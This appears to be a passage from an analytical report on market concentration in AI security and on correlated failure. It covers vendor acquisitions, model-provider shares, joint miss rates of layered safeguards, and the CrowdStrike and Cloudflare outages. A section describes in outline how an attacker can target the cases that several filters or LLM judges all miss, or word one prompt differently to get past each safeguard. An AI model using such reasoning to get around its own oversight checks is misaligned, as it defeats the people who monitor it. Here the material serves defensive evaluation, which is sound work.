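Startups built many of the first products for securing AI systems, and large vendors soon bought those startups. In late 2025, Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight large vendors that had spent more than $2 billion on such startups in 18 months. Several of the purchase prices are estimates.

| Buyer | Startup | What the buyer wanted it for | Price |
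|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | A new product line for securing AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing AI models | About $500 million |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | Controlling how staff and systems use AI | $300–350 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails for language models and agents | About $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detecting and responding to attacks on AI | $260 million |
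| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring the use of generative AI | About $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Protecting models while they run | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | Finding weak points in AI systems | About $105 million |

Startups do best where incumbents have no comparable product, and these deals removed that advantage. According to Forrester, the acquirers wanted skilled staff and a quicker route to market, but most of all to avoid being the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI security. Forrester also thought customers would benefit from getting the new features inside platforms they already had.

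Buying a startup leaves the number of products unchanged at first, but it can make one of them much more common. If a guardrail company has 200 customers and its new owner switches the guardrail on for 20,000, a hundred times as many organisations share whatever it misses. Many of them may have had no guardrail before, so they are still better protected than they were.

The purchases continued in 2026, and companies that make AI models joined in. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz in March. Google already sold cloud computing and AI models, so a customer can now get its cloud, model and cloud security from one owner. However, Wiz's products were still using Anthropic's Opus some weeks after the deal closed, so the owner does not necessarily supply every component.

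Two days before Google completed that deal, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for security flaws during development. Promptfoo said a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for making and running AI agents. A company that builds an agent on Frontier and tests it with Promptfoo would then rely on OpenAI to find OpenAI's own mistakes. OpenAI knows its models better than an outsider, which may improve the tests. But it also has a commercial reason not to dwell on flaws that would put customers off, and its engineers may miss the same problem in testing that they missed in development.

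CrowdStrike, which already owned Pangea, announced in November that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026). Otto (2026) describes the plan as a way to watch, test and explain AI agents. One company would then sell the tool that tests an agent before use, the monitor that watches it and the software that detects attacks on it.

Jonathan Care of KuppingerCole told Zorz that three kinds of product would become features of cloud security platforms, data security platforms or developers' tools: model scanning, which looks for malicious code and other faults in a model; AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system; and most posture management, which searches a company's systems for risky AI settings. Care thinks the software that survives as a separate product will be the kind that controls what an agent may do, and on whose behalf,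 while it is working.

Care also described standalone prompt-injection detection as "on borrowed time", predicting that the gateways that route requests to models, and the model providers' own guardrails, will take over the job. This forecast matters most for shared failure, because a provider may train its model and its filter on similar examples, and all its customers would get the same model and filter.

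### Why startups keep appearing

The number of suppliers is growing fast despite all these purchases. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) found 111 firms registered in the UK that sell security for AI systems, up from 66 a year earlier. Small and micro firms rose from 43% to 55% of the total, which suggests many of the newcomers are startups. One firm with fewer than ten employees told the researchers that it had done one AI security job the year before and 14 or 15 since.

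Of the 111 firms, 47% (about 52) have their headquarters in the UK and 40% in the United States. Only 32 specialise in AI security, and 43% of the 111 offer advice or consulting, which may not involve any product of their own. Better searching may also explain some of the increase, since the researchers had widened their use of data from company websites.

Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* is broader and lists 466 companies in 29 countries, 58% of them founded between 2023 and 2025. (Prompt Security is itself one of the startups in Forrester's list, and now belongs to SentinelOne.) About a third of the 466 are older security companies that have moved into AI, and the map keeps companies after a larger firm buys them. Even so, it shows 113 companies founded in 2025, against 13 bought that year.

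In a count of suppliers, a startup with three customers carries the same weight as Microsoft, so the count can rise even as the market becomes more concentrated. Suppose a market has ten firms with 10% each, which gives an HHI of 1,000. A few years later, two of them have 30% each, and a hundred small firms split the other 40% equally. The number of suppliers has risen from 10 to 102, but the HHI has also risen, to 1,816.

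Acquisitions can also encourage new companies, because founders and investors are more willing to start one if a large vendor is likely to buy it, and each sale gives them money for the next. Care told Zorz that investors are looking for AI companies because they expect to be able to sell them. The map fits this pattern, with 4 acquisitions in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026. New companies then supply ideas, while the large vendors serve most customers. One small British firm told the government's researchers that monopoly was not yet a problem because so many vendors were appearing, but worried that good vendors might raise prices as their portfolios grew.

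Gartner counted 400 mergers across the security industry in 2025 and noted that the ten largest vendors were still increasing their revenue, according to IT Channel Oxygen. Gartner has named the same six leaders in endpoint protection four years running, but it expects demand for AI and for suppliers outside the United States to disrupt the market. By mid-2026, security teams had made only limited use of generative AI in these products, mostly for routine tasks such as summarising incidents, so we cannot tell from current market shares who will win the market for AI agents that defend computers.

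### Few companies supply the models

The best current figures for the model layer come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the connections through which their software sends requests to a company's model. Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The squares of those shares add up to 4,067, and the remaining 5% can add at most 25. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give 2,770 from the three leaders and at most 144 from everyone else. On these figures, the model layer is more than three times as concentrated as endpoint protection, and much of that difference arose in one year.

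Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses for the study in September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. The shares therefore describe American buyers, and they give more weight to those that spend more. Menlo estimates that coding tools receive more spending than any other kind of AI application, so the shares may partly reflect which models programmers prefer.

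Many articles repeat that three companies control 88% of the market. That figure is the sum of the 40%, 27% and 21% above, from an earlier report by Menlo Ventures (2025), and it is out of date. The same three companies now have 95%. Menlo Ventures (2025) also published figures of 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, but those are shares of use, not spending. Comparing that 32% with the latest 55% would therefore exaggerate Anthropic's growth.

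*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an OpenAI investor, puts OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on models at about 56%, with Anthropic and Google gaining. The survey is older than Menlo's latest, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real change in spending. Which investor is right hardly matters for shared failure, because one provider takes more than half the money either way. A 56% share alone adds over 3,100 points to the index.

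Counting businesses instead of dollars gives a lower concentration figure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 businesses that named their main platform for building AI agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, which together contribute nearly 1,800 points. A business can use one company's platform and another's model, so the spending and platform figures measure different kinds of dependence. Anthropic could easily have most of the spending but be the main platform for few businesses if a small number of customers use its models very heavily.

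Open models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of use but only 4% of spending in Menlo Ventures' figures, because they are much cheaper. Measuring by spending therefore overstates how concentrated use is. A cheap open model that checks every incoming email may matter more to a company's safety than an expensive model that writes a weekly report. Spending on open models is also concentrated, which limits the variety they add. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives 61% of US spending on open models, 岳 reports, and Chinese models together receive 89%.

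### What nobody has counted

There are no comparable market shares for the open-source libraries inside AI products. Most are free, so their share can't be calculated from revenue. Downloads are a poor substitute because one company's automated systems may download the same library thousands of times, while another company downloads it once and copies it to every server. A better measure would be the number of organisations that run each library, weighted by what they use it for.

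Libraries can also concentrate risk where buyers think they have spread it. LiteLLM, which attackers compromised in 2026, gives software a common way to send requests to models from many providers. A security vendor might adopt it so it can switch between models. If its competitors do the same, they all depend less on any one model provider but come to share a dependence on LiteLLM.

The most important missing information is which models security vendors use. Menlo and a16z surveyed businesses in general, and BCG's survey of security chiefs covered the providers they use directly, not the models inside the products they buy. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), came closer by surveying 50 AI security providers about how they use AI in their work. The most common answers, at 59% each, were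 testing applications for flaws and using AI to help scan code or develop software securely. Measuring shared dependence would also require knowing which model is used for each task and how many customers rely on it.

Company announcements fill only a little of the gap. They show that several large vendors use Claude Opus, but vendors have more reason to announce a famous model than an obscure one, and they rarely explain how much of a product depends on it. A vendor's own brand can also leave a model's origin unclear. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike unveiled models called SafeMind in September 2026, but the name doesn't show whether CrowdStrike built them from scratch or adapted another company's.

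If security vendors divided their spending as Menlo's businesses do, two dollars picked at random would go to the same model provider about 41% of the time. The true figure could be well above or below that. Vendors need models that will discuss malicious code without refusing, and labs offer some of their strongest models only to selected companies, both of which could push vendors towards the same few providers. But a vendor that scans billions of events a day has a strong reason to use small, cheap models of its own for most of the work.

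## How to calculate the harm from shared failure

The extra harm from a concentrated market depends on how much worse it is for many organisations to fail at once than for the same number to fail separately. The examples in this section use simple arithmetic with invented failure rates to show which assumptions matter most.

### A thousand firms and their vendors

Suppose a thousand firms use one vendor's endpoint agent, and each year the vendor has a 1% chance of a failure that disables the agent for every customer. If one firm losing its protection counts as one firm-outage, the average is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 firm-outages a year. Now suppose ten vendors serve 100 firms each, every vendor has the same 1% chance of failure, and the failures are independent. The average is still 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 firm-outages a year.

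With one vendor, no firms go down in 99 years out of 100, and all thousand go down in the remaining year. With ten vendors, at least one fails in about 9.6% of years, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

If a firm loses the same amount however many others are down, the two arrangements are equally bad. But a firm, like the hospitals in the earlier example, may lose more when others are down too. If each firm's loss grows in proportion to the number of firms down, the total harm grows with the square of that number, so an outage at 1,000 firms does 100 times as much harm as an outage at 100.

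The single vendor then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. For the ten vendors, let K be the number that fail in a year. K has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the average of K² is 0.099 + 0.1² = 0.109. Each failed vendor takes down 100 firms, so the expected harm is 0.109 × 100² = 1,090. (This counts two failures in the same year as simultaneous. If they never overlapped, the figure would be 1,000.)

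The single vendor is about nine times worse only because harm is assumed to grow with the square of the number of firms down at once. If harm grew with the power 1.5 instead, the single vendor would be about three times worse. In some cases the single vendor does less harm. If the thousand firms formed one supply chain that stopped whenever any of them was down, the chain would stop in 9.6% of years with ten vendors and in 1% with one.

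The same calculation works for a market with unequal shares:

expected harm = N² × [p² + p(1 − p)H]

Here N is the number of firms, p is each vendor's yearly chance of failure, and H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000. When p is small, expected harm rises almost in proportion to the index. An index of 1,100, roughly that of endpoint protection, gives an expected harm of about 1,190. An index of 4,067, based on Menlo Ventures' spending shares for the three largest model providers, gives about 4,130. Real vendors won't all have the same failure rate, and their shares of customers may differ from their shares of revenue.

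Now give all ten vendors one upstream component, such as an AI model, with its own 0.5% yearly chance of a failure that stops all ten products:

| Arrangement | Average firm-outages a year | Chance that all 1,000 firms go down in a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 10 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Ten vendors, nothing shared | 10 | Practically zero | 1,090 |
| Ten vendors with a shared component | 14.95 | 0.5% | 6,085 |
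| One vendor that also uses the component | 14.95 | 1.495% | 14,950 |

The component fails half as often as any one vendor, yet it multiplies the ten vendors' expected harm by more than five. Part of the increase comes from adding another thing that can fail. But even if the vendors improve their own software enough to keep each firm's total chance of an outage at 1%, the expected harm is still about 5,520.

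Once the vendors share a component, adding more of them does little to reduce the expected harm. With a thousand vendors serving one customer each, it would still be about 5,110. Halving the component's chance of failure would reduce the expected harm for the ten vendors to about 3,590.

### Why insurers worry about accumulation

Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because fires in different towns are mostly independent, so the total cost varies little from year to year. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance of an outage in a given year, and pays $1 million to each firm that has one. The average payout is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm. If the outages are independent, more than 20 firms will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If all the firms use one vendor, a single failure there could make them all claim at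 once, and the insurer would need $1 billion to cover the claims.

If the insurer pays 5% a year to hold money beyond the average payout, it has to charge each firm about $10,500 when outages are independent and about $59,500 when all the firms share a vendor, even though the average loss is the same in both cases.

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of claims from a single event. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), attacks that affect several organisations at once increase this risk, and widespread outages without an attacker have also become more important.

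In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Böhme and Kataria distinguish correlation between the systems inside one firm from correlation between the firms an insurer covers. An insider attack may disable many of a firm's systems together, but it rarely coincides with insider attacks elsewhere. A worm that exploits a flaw in Windows can disable many systems at many firms together. Correlation inside a firm affects whether the firm wants insurance, while correlation between firms affects the premium. Insurance should therefore suit insider attacks better than worms. Böhme and Kataria's *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006) combines both kinds of correlation to work out when a market for cyber-insurance can exist.

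Insurance may not be enough for the largest events. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research body, cites a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. It concludes that insurers and reinsurers cannot handle such risks alone.

The thousand-firm example also leaves out harm that spreads from one firm to another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) distinguishes "systematic" risks, which many firms face together, for instance because they run the same software, from "systemic" risks, which involve contagion and interaction between firms. For example, a hospital whose own defences work can still suffer when its payment processor goes down.

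### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

If an organisation has two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses are independent, then the joint miss rate (the share of attacks that get past both) is p₁p₂.

To allow for correlation, give each safeguard a score of 1 for an attack it misses and 0 for one it catches. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The covariance is the amount by which that average exceeds p₁p₂. The correlation, r, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

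joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both safeguards miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. With r = 0, the joint miss rate is 1%. With r = 0.4, it is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, so 46 attacks in a thousand get through instead of 10. The second safeguard is still worth having, because the first alone would let through 100. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that positive correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard without removing it.

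How serious a given value of r is depends on the safeguards' miss rates. Two safeguards with unequal miss rates can never reach r = 1, because the weaker one must miss some attacks that the other catches. If one misses 1% of attacks and the other 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.2. At that point the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing. If both safeguards miss 10%, r = 0.2 would be fairly mild.

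The formula also assumes that both safeguards check the same input. In practice they often run one after the other, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a safeguard that alters a prompt changes the next one's input.

Checking safeguards in pairs can miss shared failure among three or more. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks. All three miss the same 1%, and each misses a further 9% that the other two catch. Every pair then has a joint miss rate of 1%, the rate expected if the two were independent, so r = 0 for every pair. But all three fail together on 1% of attacks, ten times as often as they would if they were fully independent.

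### Why unrelated safeguards can fail together

A high correlation between two tools doesn't necessarily mean that they share a model or code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that correlation can arise without any shared part. They studied systems in which several programmers independently write versions of the same program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one.

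For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. Pick two programs independently. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that users actually send gives:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on an input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual chance is higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise, even when failures are rare, learning that one program failed makes it more likely that the input was hard, and so more likely that the other program failed too.

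Two email filters from unrelated companies can miss the same attacks even if they share no model, code or data. Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and each filter misses 4% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 64% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 0.04² of the ordinary attacks and 0.64² of the hard ones, so the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.4096 = 4.24%. The correlation between their misses is 0.36.

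The effect can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which each program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. In one of their hypothetical cases, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with shared difficulty it took seventeen. Voting can even increase the failure rate on inputs that most versions get wrong. If each LLM judge has a 60% chance of missing a certain kind of attack, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. A system that blocks an action whenever any one judge objects avoids this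 problem but raises more false alarms.

Experiments support the basic prediction. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on a million test cases and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues add that variety still improved reliability in the same experiment. Groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups.

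Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered developers who deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, and this covariance can be negative.

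Suppose half of all attacks hide instructions in ordinary prose and half use disguised code. One safeguard misses 2% of the prose attacks and 18% of the code attacks, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of each kind, which is better than the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a negative correlation in a real system. They also warn against choosing a second tool only because it differs from the first. For example, if one of the email filters is paired with a crude tool that misses half of all attacks, whether ordinary or hard, their misses are uncorrelated, but 5% of attacks get past both. Pairing the filter with its equally good but correlated competitor lets through only 4.24%.

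Models can also fail together because they share training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the conjunctive error, which occurs when every model in a group gets the same input wrong. If the models differ only in the random choices made during training, retraining one with new random choices may fix its error. But if the shared data contain no example of a rare type of case, retraining on the same data is unlikely to help. Suppose one attack in a thousand is of a certain type. A random sample of 1,000 attacks has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, compared with 0.7% for a sample of 5,000.

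### The coincident-failure ratio and the effective number of layers

The coincident-failure ratio is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they tend to coincide. Ghanem defines it for an AI model that writes code and a tool that checks the code. Suppose the checker misses 20% of flaws planted by people but 50% of the model's own flaws. The ratio is 50 / 20 = 2.5. If the model puts a flaw in 10% of its programs, the checker misses a flaw in 5% of all programs, instead of the 2% expected if the failures were independent.

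Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the joint miss rate into an effective number of layers, which is how many independent safeguards would produce the same joint rate:

effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two safeguards. If each misses 10% of attacks and the joint miss rate is 4.6%, the result is ln(0.046) / ln(0.1) = 1.34. The two safeguards together therefore give about as much protection as 1.34 independent ones.

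| Two safeguards that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate | r | Coincident-failure ratio | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always miss the same attacks | 10% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Their correlation is 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.34 |
| They share only hard inputs | 4.24% | 0.36 | 4.24 | 1.37 |
| They are independent | 1% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| They have opposite strengths | 0.36% | −0.07 | 0.36 | 2.44 |

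The coincident-failure ratio depends heavily on how often each safeguard fails. Two identical safeguards have a ratio of 100 if each misses 1% of attacks but only 2 if each misses half, even though their failures overlap completely in both cases.

The effective number of layers has a similar problem when miss rates are unequal. For the safeguards that miss 1% and 20%, the minimum is 1.48 layers, which occurs when they overlap completely and the weaker one adds nothing. Yang reports this minimum beside each result. A high number also doesn't mean that a defence is good. Two independent safeguards that each miss half of all attacks count as two full layers, but together they let through 25% of attacks. Two identical safeguards that miss 1% count as only one layer and let through 1%.

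These measures are also usually calculated only for missed attacks. When either of two safeguards can block an action, correlation between their false alarms helps by reducing the share of legitimate actions blocked. If each safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions, together they block 9.75% when their false alarms are independent but only 5% when the alarms always coincide.

### An attacker who looks for the common weakness

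All these measures are averages over some set of attacks, and a real attacker need not send the same mix. The two email filters in the earlier example both miss 4.24% of attacks. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard to catch and sends only those will get past both filters 0.64² = 41% of the time. If the company then recalculated the measures on those attacks, it would find a correlation of 0, a ratio of 1 and two effective layers, because each filter misses hard attacks independently of the other. The measures would show full independence even though the filters were letting through almost ten times the share of attacks they did before.

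The pair with opposite strengths is much more robust, since it misses 0.36% of prose attacks and 0.36% of code attacks. An attacker gains nothing by changing the mix of the two, unless they discover a third kind of attack that both safeguards are weak against.

An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through at least once after about 69 attempts when the joint miss rate is 1%, and after about 15 attempts when it is 4.6%.

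When a thousand firms depend on the same component, it may be reasonable to assume a fixed yearly chance of accidental failure, but attackers choose their targets. A component that gives attackers access to a thousand firms is worth far more effort than one that gives access to a hundred, so its chance of compromise may rise with each vendor that adopts it.

Yang measured the effective number of layers on a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, and warns that a system with a result near 2 is still vulnerable to an attack aimed at the cases both layers miss. Testing each safeguard against its own tailor-made attack does not solve this problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that an attacker may be able to get the same harmful request past each of two safeguards, but only by wording it differently for each. For example, a prompt has to be fluent to get past a filter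 for strange-looking text, but fluency does not help it past a classifier that judges meaning. Separate tests can therefore make two safeguards look more alike than they are on any single prompt. They also do not predict how the whole system will perform, so a company that wants to know what an attacker could achieve against its combined safeguards has to attack them together.

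## Faulty updates that disable many organisations at once

A faulty update to a security tool can leave many organisations without their defences on the same day, even if nobody attacks them. Vendors update these tools constantly, often send an update to every customer at once, and give the tools deep access to the computers they protect. All three practices help stop attacks, but together they let one mistake spread widely before anyone can react.

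### Why security tools update fast and run deep

A supplier that discovers a new attack at one customer wants to protect all the others before the attack reaches them. CrowdStrike (2024) explains that security products routinely send out content updates, which can contain patterns for recognising new threats or instructions to gather more data. If a supplier first tested each update on a few customers for a week, the rest would get the new protection a week later.

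Many security tools also run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the rest of the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives the reasons. A tool in the kernel can see activity across the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. It is also harder for attackers to switch off, even with administrator rights.

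Running security software in the kernel makes small errors more damaging. If an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and carry on, but a serious error in kernel code stops the whole computer. The danger comes from this design rather than the vendor's size. Sophos, which has a much smaller market share than CrowdStrike, also uses kernel drivers.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

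CrowdStrike updates its Falcon agent in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions of the agent go first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In July 2024, small content files, the other kind of update, skipped these stages and went from CrowdStrike's cloud to all customers at once.

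In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the agent, which could watch for attacks that abuse named pipes, a way for programs to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new feature compared patterns entered by CrowdStrike's engineers with data from the computer, one piece of data for each pattern. The feature was faulty because its definition listed 21 fields for these patterns, but the agent's code supplied only 20 pieces of data.

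Nobody noticed the missing data for nearly five months, because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the agent never had to look up that data.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a real pattern in the 21st field. The agent tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and accessed an invalid memory address. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed. Microsoft's analysis of crash reports confirmed the cause.

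CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch:

- Its developers ran 12 automated test cases, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- In March it ran a stress test, using a file that would match any value.
- It released four files in March and April, which worked because they also had the wildcard.
- A program called the Content Validator checked the July file before release, but it assumed that the agent would supply 21 pieces of data.

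This is an example of correlated safeguards. Several layers of checks all missed the same fault because none made the agent read the 21st field. CrowdStrike relied on these earlier results and did not test the July file on a working agent. A test on almost any Windows computer with version 7.11 would have caused a crash and revealed the problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. Customers who had chosen to keep their agent a version or two behind had no protection if that version was 7.11 or later, because the choice did not apply to content files. Mac and Linux computers were unharmed, as were Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes.

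Withdrawing the file rarely fixed computers that had already crashed. The agent had saved the file to disk and starts early when Windows boots, so a computer would typically crash again before it could download a correction. Somebody had to get direct access to each machine and repair it by hand. If each repair takes 15 minutes, a company with 5,000 crashed computers needs 1,250 hours of work, or about three weeks for ten technicians.

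By 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows agents online as before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation. But this count includes computers that never crashed, so it does not measure what share of the crashed machines were working again.

The faulty file contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike says these rules are separate from the agent's AI models, which it releases in stages as part of the agent. The outage is therefore evidence about how suppliers deliver updates, not about whether AI makes good security decisions.

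### What the outage cost

The most widely quoted estimate of the damage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages at technology suppliers, estimated that the update disrupted 124 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at an average direct cost of about $44 million each. Health companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. Airlines lost about $860 million, Firstpost reports. These three industries bore nearly three-quarters of the total.

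Parametrix estimated the losses with its own financial model rather than from the affected companies' accounts. The model drew on its monitoring of whether thousands of technology companies' services are working. The total leaves out Microsoft, every company outside the Fortune 500, and any knock-on losses at companies that depended on the 124. The worldwide cost was therefore probably well above $5.4 billion, though Parametrix sells outage insurance and so benefits when outages look expensive. The $5.4 billion is about 11% of the average daily revenue of the companies in the study.

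Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the losses, or $0.54–1.08 billion, because large companies tend to have low policy limits and to pay the first part of any loss themselves. Fortune (2024) reports similar estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube. At CyberCube's figures, the outage could still be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber-insurance, CIO Dive reports. Insurers could pay for it mainly because their customers bore most of the cost.

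### What happened at hospitals

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues measured the effect on US hospitals from outside, using a system they already had for detecting ransomware attacks. Every three hours, the system probed each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. They considered a hospital disrupted if this number differed from its recent average by at least two standard deviations. They also regularly tested the connections through which hospitals share patient records with other software.

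Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption immediately after the update. Outages in records connections are the clearest sign that the update caused the disruptions. These outages averaged 6 a day in the two weeks before, rose to 128 on 19 July, and averaged 10.5 a day in the two weeks after.

Four researchers then investigated what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. They linked 239 (22%) directly to patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans and health records. Another 169 (15%) supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions that the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

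The study can't show whether any patients were harmed. A system that stopped responding over the internet may still have worked inside the hospital, and staff may have managed with paper. All the hospitals used records software from one company, Epic. The method works less well for services in the cloud or behind a firewall. A threshold of two standard deviations flags a few hospitals even on an ordinary day, so some of the 759 may have had unrelated problems.

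### Why a modest market share did so much harm

CrowdStrike had only about 15% of its market in 2023, according to Firstpost, and its faulty update reached fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines. Guy Carpenter estimated that fewer than 1% of companies with cyber-insurance were affected. Yet the outage hit every Fortune 500 airline and about three-quarters of the Fortune 500's top health companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the contrast to CrowdStrike's use by companies that run many critical services.

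CrowdStrike's customers were clustered among the largest companies. If 15% of the Fortune 500 used CrowdStrike, the chance that two of them picked at random both used it would be about 2%. In fact 298 of them did, which makes the chance about 35%. (The comparison is rough, because the 15% is a share of revenue and a company that counts as a customer may run Falcon on only some of its machines.)

The time of day may also have mattered. The file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office computers were off. Hospitals and airports keep many machines running all night, so those machines were more likely to receive the file.

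Even if all 124 disrupted companies were CrowdStrike customers, they made up only 42% of the 298 customers. Parametrix found that software and IT companies were among the least affected, and attributed this to their use of Linux on their cloud servers. A computer crashed only if it ran both the CrowdStrike agent and Windows. Companies that ran the agent only on other operating systems avoided the crashes, so variety in operating systems protected them from a fault in their security tool.

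### Cloudflare's bot detector

The next large failure involved an AI detector directly. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a person rather than an automated program. Website owners can block requests with low scores.

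The model bases its scores on about 60 features, or traits of a request, which it reads from a feature file. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly. The software that reads the file sets aside a fixed amount of memory in advance, so it had a limit of 200 features.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the access permissions in a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to use, so it began returning duplicate rows from a second part. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features. The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic could not handle a file that large, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

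Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to focus on the file causing the failures. The database change was rolling out gradually, so every five minutes the query could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected a huge attack. This seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down too. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

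Other Cloudflare products failed too, because they depended on the same software. Most users of Access, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, could not log in. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, which they use to change their settings.

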